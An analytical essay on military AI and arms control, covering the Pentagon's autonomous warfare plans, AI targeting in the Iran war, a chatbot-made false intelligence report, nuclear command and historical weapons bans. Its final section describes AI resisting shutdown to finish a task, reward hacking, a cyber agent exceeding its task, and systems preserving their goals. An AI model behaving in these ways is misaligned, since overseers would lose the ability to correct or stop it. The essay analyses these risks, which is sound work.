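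Hegseth also plans new occupational specialties and career paths for what he called autonomous warfighters, Military Times reports. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component command. Hegseth explained in his speech that "lasting change must be anchored in military command structures". He wants AI to be hard to remove from national security, which is what Kissinger and Allison feared.

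The command is planned for 1 October 2027 but still needs approval from Congress. A Senate committee has approved a proposal for such a command in the 2027 defence policy bill, but the bill is still pending and the House would also have to agree. The start-up money is supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Myers (2026) reported on 25 October in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the reconciliation bill's passage was in doubt.

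An interim effort, Project Agincourt, will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together to develop systems quickly and test them in exercises and, "when possible", in combat. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* describes a separate study of future warfare, due in January 2027 and led by Elon Musk, the arms maker Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich.

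The plan's name makes the equipment sound more advanced than it is. Most of the existing programmes that the announcement builds on are uncrewed vehicles with some autonomy, such as drones that fly beside piloted fighters and a Navy tanker aircraft. Neither is necessarily an autonomous weapon. The spending is also mostly on vehicles. The 2026 defence budget had a dedicated line for AI and autonomy for the first time, worth $13.4 billion, or 1.3 per cent of the total. Of that, $9.4 billion went to aerial drones and $1.2 billion to supporting AI software.

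The new command is planned to start one year before the five-year forecast in the Foreign Affairs essay ends. Congress can still add limits on what the command may field or delegate before it passes the bill, and those limits would be a form of advance restraint at the national level.

### China

China's armed forces have had a programme of "intelligentization" for about a decade. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes its aims: AI decision aids for rapid attacks on an enemy's ability to find and strike targets, drone swarms that overwhelm defences, and information attacks and cyberattacks aimed at people's thinking. The Information Support Force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is building a network to combine data from units on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

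Researchers have examined over 9,000 requests for AI-related proposals published by China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). That many requests is good evidence that the PLA has organised and budgeted for AI. It is weaker evidence that the PLA uses AI, because the requests are for things it does not yet have. China has also not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat record to compare with the American one.

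China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and damage the global balance, according to War on the Rocks (2026). But its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. A government can hold both views, and the American position is similar.

Chinese companies make stronger claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one firm, Jing'an, boasted on social media of using AI to lock onto more than 100 American warships and dozens of aircraft within days in early 2026, and of recording over 100,000 movements. American officials and former analysts doubted that such firms could penetrate US stealth communications. Ship and flight data are widely available, so the firm may have tracked a good deal without any secret capability. A company's advertisement is also not evidence of what the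 PLA uses.

On this evidence, China has set up organisations and budgets for AI in national security, but it is unknown whether it uses AI routinely or relies on it in war plans. American officials who cite China as a reason to move quickly are therefore comparing what the US has deployed with what China intends to do.

### Ukraine and Iran

Maven supplied target coordinates to Ukrainian forces in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware. Air Force Times, which interviewed drone operators, reports that Ukrainians also build semi-autonomous targeting systems and use them at the front. A person still makes part of the decision, so these systems fall short of autonomous weapons. Hegseth drew a lesson from Ukraine about speed of adaptation, and he cited the war as a reason for the new command.

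The war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began in late February 2026, is the best-documented case of AI in a large air campaign. The moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* remarked that it gave many people in national security their first look at AI used this way in practice. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 10,000 in the first four weeks, an average of one every four minutes. Reports agree that they used Maven.

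Press accounts disagree about what Maven did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Air Force Times, drawing on The Washington Post, says the software provided hundreds of strike coordinates. Tom's Hardware, drawing on SpaceNews, says it enabled the "processing" of 1,000 targets. Of these tasks, only suggesting a target comes close to choosing whom to attack. The share of strikes that began with a machine's suggestion is unclear.

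Claims about efficiency need similar care. The head of the agency that then oversaw Maven said at a Palantir conference that Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. A speech at the supplier's event is poor evidence of performance in combat, and recommendations are useful only if they are right. According to another report, about 20 people at one Army headquarters matched the output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. If that is true, the Army would struggle to return to the old method because it no longer has the staff.

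Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, and military leaders have repeatedly given similar assurances. Task & Purpose, however, calls the extent of AI's part in the process "fluid". The Decoder cites a report that oversight of human review was underfunded. With many teams working at once, a rate of one strike every four minutes does not show how long anyone spent on each.

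One strike in late February hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, an American analyst had noticed in 2019 that a supposed naval building had changed. The analyst recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, and commanders never saw it. The known failures are an outdated database and a broken procedure, and these findings do not show that AI proposed the school as a target.

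Much less is known about Iran's use of AI. AI Frontiers states that Iran used AI to track and target ships and helicopters, but it names no system, so this is more a claim than documented use.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

CNN reported in 2026 that a false intelligence report made with AI had nearly led American forces to seize a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts linked to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, then sent it round the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft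 were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

Four people told CNN that the military moved towards an interception, but there has been no official confirmation. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the detail of the armed boarding party to two of the four. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. War on the Rocks has since repeated the story without adding support for it.

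Only one source said that the incident "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese vessel on a false charge would certainly have caused a crisis, but nobody knows how Beijing would have responded, so the claim that AI nearly caused a clash is plausible but unproven. There is stronger support for the claim that a chatbot's error passed through normal channels and set a military operation in motion. That claim is also more useful here because it is a sign that AI is used routinely in intelligence. Officials treated the intelligence product as ordinary because it looked like any other. People familiar with the government's AI systems say there is no single standard for checking what those systems produce.

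Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, where the analyst worked, said around that time that troops must "be very careful" about using AI in lethal force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026).

### Nuclear command

Nuclear forces have used automation for decades. Computers process warning data from satellites and radars, carry messages and guide missiles, but people decide whether to launch. American law calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Biden and Xi endorsed human control in 2024.

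AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely ever to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The main obstacle is political, since leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives, and autocrats are even less inclined to. In China the authority rests with Xi himself, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Chinese military AI is meant to tighten control from Beijing. There are also technical obstacles, because an enemy could try to fool an AI system by manipulating the data it receives, and there is no record of nuclear wars to train it on. Nor is there much military need. AI helps most with repeatedly finding moving targets over a long campaign, whereas nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance.

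Chinese procurement seems to support this. None of the 9,000 published requests concerned AI for nuclear decisions, but a project of that kind would presumably be secret.

The argument is strong when leaders decide deliberately whether to hand over control of a launch, but weaker when they decide under threat. Soviet leaders were confident in themselves, yet in the 1980s they built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if an attack had killed them. Most accounts say that duty officers stayed in the loop, but the leaders had agreed in advance to let a partly automatic system act in their place. AI Frontiers itself describes pressure towards such delegation, because missiles that manoeuvre around sensors could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to under ten.

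AI can also affect a nuclear decision without making it. War on the Rocks describes risks in early warning, where a system might report a false threat or distort a real one, and in advice to leaders. In a King's College London study, language models playing out international crises resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulations. A president is unlikely to follow such a model blindly, but may well receive an intelligence assessment without knowing that a chatbot wrote it, as officers apparently did in the case of the Chinese ship. A pledge to keep people in charge of launches would not cover such assessments.

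### The case that armed forces adopt slowly

This evidence may exaggerate how deeply AI is embedded. Armed forces buy slowly, and announcements come before actual use. Hegseth himself justified the new command by saying that the Pentagon's purchasing system cannot keep up with the technology.

Maven took more than nine years to get from its first contract work to its own permanent place in the budget. ChatGPT's adoption was also slow, though on a smaller scale. OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract in the summer of 2025, and in June 2026 it promised to bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The delay past early July was almost twice the 30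 days that Hegseth's memorandum allows for a new model. The memorandum also promised GenAI.mil at every classification level, but at the end of June the Pentagon's AI chief was still describing that as a plan.

Older systems are even harder to replace. The target database behind the Minab strike dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. Its automated successor is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism.

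This evidence counts against any claim that AI already runs the American military, but it does not show that AI is coming into use slowly, which is what matters for restraint. American forces used Maven in a war months before its permanent funding was due, and a soldier can use a chatbot long before the Pentagon has a rule for it. Progress on formal purchasing, data and oversight is slow, and that makes fast use more dangerous. In the Iran campaign, the software worked faster than before while commanders relied on a database with seven-year-old imagery.

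The slow-adoption argument is most convincing about organisations and careers. Officers have to train and win promotion in a new specialty before they form a constituency that defends it, which takes longer than contracting for software.

### Functions that restraint could still precede

The United States already uses AI regularly in staff work, intelligence and conventional targeting, so it is too late to negotiate restraints before AI is in use there. The organisations, careers and budgets built around AI are only partly in place, and Maven is far ahead of the autonomous command. It is unknown whether any American war plan would fail without AI, but the loss of older systems and the pressure on exercises both make that more likely.

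No state is known to have handed nuclear launch decisions to AI, so this is the clearest case where restraints could still come before adoption. It may also be the easiest use of AI to give up, because leaders do not want to delegate these decisions. Restraints on AI used for early warning or for advising leaders in a crisis would be harder to negotiate. Outsiders know little about how much AI is already used for these purposes, and the rules would have to cover analysts' work as well as launch systems.

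Large forces of autonomous weapons may also not be embedded yet. The United States has the plan and some of the vehicles, but the command that would spread them still needs a law and money. AI agents that carry an operation from planning to attack may not be embedded yet either. Hegseth wanted a first demonstration of them by July 2026, which would count as trial use.

In intelligence and targeting, states could still require analysts to label AI-generated reports, or commanders to have a person check the age of the data behind each target. These rules would limit a capability already in service, as did most of the nuclear limits that Kissinger helped negotiate.

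## Whether restraint is harder once a weapon is in service

Kissinger and Allison assume that armed forces will give up a technology much less readily once they rely on it. This is true of some weapons, but states have also failed to stop weapons that hardly existed yet and scrapped others that they had in service by the thousand.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem for technology in general in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harm to justify changing it. By the time the harm is plain, he wrote, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*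 (2018) quotes his explanation that the technology has by then become part of the economic and social fabric.

Kissinger and Allison rely on Collingridge's claim that controlling a technology late is difficult, though he did not say it was impossible. His point about acting early counts against them, because a government that restrains military AI before it knows what the technology does in war may well restrain the wrong thing.

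*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds it less of an obstacle than it sounds. Governments required cleaner cars only after millions of polluting ones were on the road. In the United States, tighter controls on coal-fired power stations reduced the estimated yearly deaths caused by their pollution from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010.

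Late control worked in such cases because regulators already understood the pollutants, and because the damage built up slowly enough for them to catch up. The article finds control hardest where a technology is diffuse and weakly defined, which is a fair description of AI. Regulators could also impose the same rule on every company in the country, whereas a state that gives up a weapon cannot force its rival to do the same.

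Acting early is only one of the remedies Collingridge proposed. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists others, including keeping several technical options open, making decisions easier to correct and managing entrenchment. For an army, this would mean keeping some older systems and the people who can run them, and holding exercises without AI. An army could do this without a treaty or a forecast of what AI will become. The United States is doing roughly the opposite, since it has retired older systems in favour of Maven and Hegseth has threatened the funding of exercises that leave AI out.

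### What makes a weapon hard to give up

Several things raise the cost of giving up a weapon in service, and they do not all work in the same way.

One reason restraint is harder once a weapon is in service is the money already spent on it. When states negotiated the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives, Australia made sure the definition let it keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank charges. In strict economic terms, money already spent should not affect the decision, but a government that scraps a new weapon has to buy a replacement and explain the waste to its voters.

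Doctrine, the accepted teaching on how to fight, can persist after the evidence turns against it. Between the world wars, British air commanders came to believe that bombing cities would break an enemy's will, and they invested heavily in long-range bombers. By 1939 Britain's air force was designed for this kind of war. German morale did not collapse under the bombing that followed, but the campaign continued.

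Weapons also gain supporters whose careers or profits depend on them. General Amos Fries, who headed the US Chemical Warfare Service after the First World War, argued that fighting with gas was as sportsmanlike as fighting with machine guns. His service and its allies in industry lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using gas, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

Dependence is more serious, because a state that gives up a weapon it cannot replace also gives up some of its security. Landmines are a cheap way to defend a long land border. Finland joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and destroyed its stocks, but by early 2026 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had all left the treaty. They wanted the mines back because they feared a growing threat from Russia. None of them had kept these mines in regular service, so embedding had little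 to do with the decision.

A state may fear that it will give up a weapon while its enemy does not. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". States also have this fear before a weapon enters service, and it is often worse then because neither side knows what the other is building.

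When both sides have a weapon, fear of retaliation can help keep them from using it. Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas in the Second World War but hardly used gas in battle. Japan used it against China, which had none. So having a weapon in service makes it harder for states to abolish it, but may make it easier for them to agree not to use it. Kissinger and Allison speak only of "restraints" and do not distinguish between abolishing a weapon and agreeing not to use it.

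### Desirability and feasibility

Lamberth and Scharre give the most useful account of why some arms control works. They argue that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a longer version of their study as *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022).

Whether states want to limit a weapon depends mainly on how they weigh its military value against what Lamberth and Scharre call its perceived horribleness. A weapon may seem horrible because it causes cruel injuries, kills civilians indiscriminately, makes war more likely or threatens the political order. Governments banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because they value them more.

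Whether states can make a limit work depends on the other four factors in this table.

| Factor | A case where it helped | A case where it hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Military value against horror | Chemical weapons are cruel and rarely decide battles | Nuclear weapons give their owners a unique advantage |
| Clarity | "No gas" needs no interpretation | The 1907 rule against bombing "undefended" towns left room for argument |
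| Ability to comply | Leaders could keep gas in storage under central control | In August 1940 German bombers strayed over London by mistake, and restraint soon collapsed |
| Ability to check | Satellites could observe missile launchers | The Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme after the 1972 ban |
| Number of states needed | Two states were enough for the 1972 limit on missile defences | Russia complained that the 1987 missile treaty left out China |

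A treaty's legal status hardly matters in this account. States have broken binding treaties in wartime and kept informal understandings for decades. They usually observe a limit because they fear that others will respond to a violation in kind.

Timing matters only because it changes the other factors. Before a weapon enters service, fewer states have it and nobody depends on it, so agreement should be easier. But states also know less about how useful or horrific it will be, and they find it harder to write a rule that will still fit in ten years. CNAS describes effects in both directions. It cites the legal scholar Sean Watts, who lists wide deployment among the factors that make a weapon harder to regulate. But Watts and another legal scholar, Rebecca Crootof, treat the weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. Lamberth and Scharre say only that early bans may be easier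 "in some cases".

### Six bans agreed in advance

States have banned several weapons before they had them in regular service. The table lists six well-known cases.

| Agreement | What states gave up | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on balloons, 1899 | Dropping explosives from balloons, for five years | No. It lapsed, several great powers stayed out of the 1907 renewal, and a German airship bombed Liège in August 1914 |
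| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests in Antarctica | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and all weapons on the moon | Yes, though in 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone | Yes |
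| Environmental Modification Convention, 1977 | Using the environment as a weapon, where the effects are widespread, lasting or severe | Yes |
| Protocol on Blinding Lasers, 1995 | Lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently | Yes |

Five of the six held, which supports acting early, though a few details weaken that support. The environmental ban was only partly pre-emptive, since the United States had already seeded clouds over Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War to prolong the monsoon and flood enemy supply routes. Lamberth and Scharre also count the 1972 ban on biological weapons as pre-emptive, which is generous, because both superpowers had already run programmes to make them.

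The table also omits the failure of the 1899 declaration on poison gas. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* recounts that that year's conference adopted three declarations on weapons, covering balloons, bullets that expand in the body, and projectiles that spread poison gas. When Germany made the first large gas attack, at Ypres in April 1915, its soldiers opened canisters by hand and let the wind carry the chlorine. Germany then pointed out that the declaration covered only projectiles. It had already fired gas shells, with no effect, so the loophole was as much an excuse for the attack as a cause of it. Still, the delegates had tried to define a weapon that nobody had used on a large scale, and their definition was too narrow.

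Negotiators made the opposite mistake with expanding bullets, which police forces now prefer because the bullets are less likely to pass through a target and hit a bystander. The negotiators of the laser ban avoided both problems when they defined the weapon by its purpose. They set no limit on a laser's power; engineers would soon have made such a limit obsolete. CNAS recommends the same approach for other new technologies.

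### Submarines

The submarine best illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, because states had a chance to ban it both before and after they knew what it could do.

At the 1899 Hague conference, Russia proposed a ban on submarines. Navies had few of them, and many delegates thought their short range made them useful only for defending coasts, which would mostly help small countries. A divided conference voted the ban down. Hardly anyone foresaw that submarines would attack merchant shipping across oceans.

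Submarines could not easily follow the existing law of the sea, which required a warship to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and to see its crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for a captured crew. Germany mostly followed these rules at the start of the First World War. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In 1915 Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning. It held back for a time after American protests, but in January 1917 it declared unrestricted submarine warfare, which helped bring the United States into the war.

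Britain proposed banning submarines at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, after the First World War had shown what they could do. France and others refused, saying that the problem was how navies had used them. Governments instead reaffirmed the existing rules on attacking merchant ships, in 1930 and again in 1936. Hitler ordered his submarines to obey those rules on the day Britain entered the Second World War, but he began to relax the order within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

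Embedding explains part of this failure, since France wanted to keep a weapon it already had. But the rules of 1930 and 1936 would probably have failed no matter how early states had agreed on them, because submarine crews could not follow them and survive. In 1899, when states would have given up very little by accepting a ban, they did not see why they needed one.

### Early bans and military value

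States gave up little that they wanted in the five early bans that held, which should worry anyone who cites those bans as precedents for AI. Missile submarines can move and hide, so a launcher fixed to the seabed would have added little to them. Missiles on land were easier to control than bombs in orbit. States had little to fight over in Antarctica. CNAS finds that bans on taking war into new places have worked only where the ban was clear and breaking it would have had little military value.

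Trager (2022) writes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that arms control "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons were easier to achieve because some powerful countries considered those weapons less effective than others they had.

The table below sorts the main cases by value as well as by timing.

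| | Agreed before the weapon was in service | Agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| States saw little value in it, or had a good substitute | Antarctica, orbit, seabed, environmental modification, blinding lasers: held | Chemical weapons, expanding bullets: mostly held |
| States saw high value in it | Bombing from balloons, gas shells before 1914: failed. Nuclear weapons, for states without them: mostly held | Submarine warfare, bombing of cities: failed. US and Soviet missile limits: held for decades, then ended |

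Restraint worked for weapons of little value whether it was agreed before or after the weapons entered service, while the record for valuable weapons is mixed either way. In these cases, a weapon's value predicts the outcome better than the date of the agreement does.

There are only about a dozen cases, however, and it is hard to judge a weapon's value without knowing what happened to it, so a sceptic could not have filled in this table in 1899. Bombing from balloons looks valuable now because aircraft became so important, and seabed weapons look useless partly because nobody developed them. Gas moved from one row to the other as armies that had hoped it would win the First World War learned that it would not.

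Blinding lasers are the usual counterexample to the claim that early bans cover only useless weapons. By the early 1990s, armies could expect to field lasers that would take enemy soldiers out of combat by permanently blinding them. States banned these lasers even though they had some military value and many countries could have built them.

The reply is only partly successful. The ban covers weapons designed to blind permanently but lets armies use "dazzlers", which blind people for a short time, so armies kept much of the benefit without the cruelty. Crootof has argued that the laser ban is a poor precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. However, it does suggest a model for narrower limits on AI, in which states give up one especially dangerous use and keep a less dangerous way of doing the same job. For example, a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would let armies keep weapons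 that attack people under a person's control. Armies would still lose more than they did under the laser ban, because speed and the ability to fight without a radio link are among the main reasons for wanting autonomy.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better counterexample, since no weapon is more valuable than the bomb. When states negotiated it, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but today only nine do. Most of the others agreed to give up a weapon they did not yet have, though it would have made them safer from attack, and most have kept their word. But the treaty let five powers keep their arsenals, and the strongest of them had strong reasons to enforce it on everyone else. Trager proposes a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons, with a few states allowed to develop them and security guarantees for those that decline. This arrangement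 would not stop the United States and China from arming against each other, which Kissinger and Allison most wanted to prevent.

### Whether agreement has to wait for harm

Some of this history supports the opposite view, that states agree to restrain a weapon only after they have seen what it does. CNAS notes that nobody fully understood the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until armed forces had used them. The Geneva Protocol followed a war in which gas had injured soldiers on both sides, and the hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis. In 1980 states agreed on rules for placing landmines away from civilians, but many armies ignored them. By the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines in 68 countries were killing thousands of civilians. A coalition of campaign groups then pushed governments into the 1997 ban. The treaty's members have since destroyed over 53 million mines, though the United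 States, Russia and China never joined.

If this view is right, states rarely agree to restraints early. But harm alone has not been enough to produce agreement. Gas caused less than one per cent of the deaths in the First World War, yet it led to a lasting ban because states did not think it was worth having. Bombing in the Second World War killed hundreds of thousands of civilians and destroyed whole cities, but states thought it was worth having and afterwards came to accept it.

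States have not always waited for a weapon to cause harm before banning it. Russia developed an exploding bullet in the 1860s, then called the conference that banned such bullets in 1868. The ban on blinding lasers came before any army had blinded enemy soldiers on a large scale. People could easily imagine both injuries, so states may have had less need to see them happen before agreeing to a ban.

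Disasters may be less likely to prompt restraints on AI than on weapons such as gas, because AI's part in a disaster can be hard to see. The victims of a gas attack are easy to recognize. Opponents of AI targeting could not cite the school strike in Minab as clear evidence, because the known failures do not show that AI proposed the target. If a chatbot wrote a false warning and a human signed it, the warning could cause a crisis without anyone outside the government learning of the chatbot's role.

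Armed forces also learn how useful a weapon is by using it in war, and this can favour restraint. Lamberth and Scharre think that inflated ideas of AI as a "game-changing" technology make states reluctant to limit it, and that these ideas will become more realistic as armies use it. They add that the systems may by then be harder to regulate because armies have adopted them. An army would be more willing to bargain away AI tools that had disappointed it than ones it found indispensable. Whether a delay helps therefore depends on how well military AI works, which nobody knew in 2023.

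### When timing decides the outcome

Timing matters most for weapons that are useful but replaceable and that only a few states have so far. Once such a weapon is in service, the need to retrain forces, buy replacements and face angry constituencies could decide whether a government agrees to limit it. Timing matters little for a weapon that promises a decisive advantage, because states will probably refuse to limit it at any stage unless they expect to lose the race or fear retaliation. It also matters little for weapons that states do not want, since they can agree to ban those at almost any time.

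The United States and China have little interest in letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, so they could probably agree on a ban as easily in 2035 as in 2026. The reason to act sooner is that an accident could happen in the meantime.

Software for intelligence and targeting is near the other end. It makes armies faster, and Kissinger and Allison were probably too late to restrain it in 2023, but an earlier appeal probably would not have worked either. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, points out that armed forces have automated their work since the Second World War and that no international agreement has ever restricted this automation. She expects advanced AI to follow the same path, because states have a weak record of controlling technologies that handle information and do not themselves destroy anything. Few governments tried to restrict automation, so the record is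 weak evidence of whether they could have, but the fact that so few tried in eighty years suggests that most did not want to.

Timing is most likely to be decisive for large forces of autonomous weapons. Their value in a war between major powers is uncertain, and the careers and commands that would give people a reason to defend them are only beginning to form. Trager sees a window of opportunity here, but his reason differs from Kissinger and Allison's. He is concerned that the weapons will spread to more countries. States would then have to destroy existing stocks and suppress existing knowledge, and software is easy to copy. Small armed drones may already be beyond control, but he thinks swarms may still need the resources of a large state.

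A weapon can become embedded in one country's forces long before it spreads to others. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, 23 years after Hiroshima, the superpowers had already built their defence around nuclear weapons, but most countries had none, so the treaty could still limit their spread.

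## What it would mean for machines to set their own objectives

The United States and the Soviet Union could scrap missiles that had been in service for years because a missile does nothing until its owner launches it. Kissinger and Allison feared that AI would not stay under its owners' control. They wrote that restraint had to come before machines "begin to set their own objectives". The phrase can mean at least four things, some of which had happened long before 2023 and one of which may never happen.

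### Four meanings

| Meaning | Example | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing steps toward a given goal | A planning assistant, told to keep a brigade supplied, proposes which bridge to repair | The goal |
| Choosing targets within a given mission | A loitering munition, sent to destroy radars, picks which radar to hit | The kind of target, the area and the time |
| Pursuing a goal that training produced but nobody intended | A cyber agent, told to test one program, breaks into another company's computers to get a better score | The task, though the agent pursues something else |
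| Adopting or revising final goals | A system, asked to design its successor, gives it aims that no person chose | Possibly nothing after the first request |

The planning assistant sets objectives in the most ordinary sense, as all planning software must. The football-playing robots in a Google laboratory shown in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023) worked the same way. Engineers told them to score and left them to learn how.

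Steps toward a harmless goal can still be dangerous. In July 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computing, told the US Senate that giving an AI system a goal is like writing a contract (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). No contract covers every circumstance, so the other party can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. For example, the goal may not cover what the system should do when someone wants to turn it off. The system cannot finish its task once it is off, so it may treat staying on as a step toward the goal. An assistant told to keep a supply line open could therefore resist an order to stop, even without any goal of its own.

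A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it detects a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, attacks radars this way. If nobody intervenes after launch, it is an autonomous weapon, but its objective never changes, even if a sensor or software failure causes it to hit a civilian radar.

The cyber agent is harder to classify. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning. An agent attempts many tasks, a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to keep collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. An agent that has learned to do its task and one that has learned to get high scores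 behave alike until there is an easier way to score. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that training much more capable systems could give them goals that conflict with human interests and carry over into situations unlike their training.

A system that designs its successor could set objectives in the fullest sense. Whoever trains a model chooses the tasks and rewards that shape its goals. A machine that made these choices unsupervised might copy the goals people had specified, distort them or pick new ones. A system could also improve itself without setting its own objectives. It can become much better at designing chips while pursuing the goal it started with, and it has some reason to keep that goal, because a successor with different goals would no longer serve the original one.

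Only unintended goals and revised final goals are strictly a machine's own, because a human supplies the goal in the other two cases.

### The experts behind the five-year forecast

Kissinger and Allison mention two years of discussions with a group of technology leaders, and Schmidt, Kissinger's co-author, is the most likely source of their forecast. Their wording is almost identical to his at an Axios event on 28 November 2023, six weeks after the essay, where MeriTalk reports he said that people would be fine until computers could "set their own objective function".

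Schmidt estimated five to ten years, though he said some people believed it would take two to four. The Hill's headline, *AI could endanger humanity in 5 years*, gave only the low end of his range. Kissinger and Allison may also have relied on the low end, since "likely" within five years is a stronger claim than any Schmidt made in his own name, but it is a guess that he was their source.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, also mentioned five years in 2023, but he was talking about intelligence. Five days before the essay appeared, he told CBS that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us". He also worried that systems might escape control by rewriting their own code, but gave no date for that. Gary Marcus replied in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that machines more intelligent than people were not close.

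Bengio told the Senate that he, Hinton and their fellow prizewinner Yann LeCun thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. The possibility that it was only five years away worried him most, because governments would probably need much longer to prepare. He thought loss of control possible in "as little as a few years", but in his scenario it starts with a goal that a human gave the AI. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reports that within six months, a handful of leading researchers had cut their estimates for "supersmart" AI from decades to potentially a few years.

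The essay reflected a fear among experts, but none of the people named here said machines were likely to set their own objectives by October 2028.

Schmidt has kept returning to the subject. In December 2024 he told ABC News that computers would soon run "on their own, deciding what they want to do", as Quartz reports. In the same interview, according to Fortune (2024), he said that people should think seriously about unplugging a system that can improve itself. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) covers a talk he gave at Harvard a year later, moderated by Allison. It reports that he expected AI to learn on its own within four years, or by the end of 2029, and said "This is not true today". The end of 2029 is more than a year past the essay's deadline, and a system that learns without instruction does not necessarily choose the objectives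 it learns for.

### Forecasts and task lengths in 2026

Forecasts made in 2026 are even further apart. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60 per cent. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though people still set its research priorities.

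*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates. The institute asked experts when AI would outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's answer was 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. People at AI companies see their systems earlier than outsiders do, but they also have an incentive to impress investors. The institute itself has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

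All these forecasts are about ability. Clark's is the most relevant to objectives, because a machine that builds its successor on its own would also choose what to train it for.

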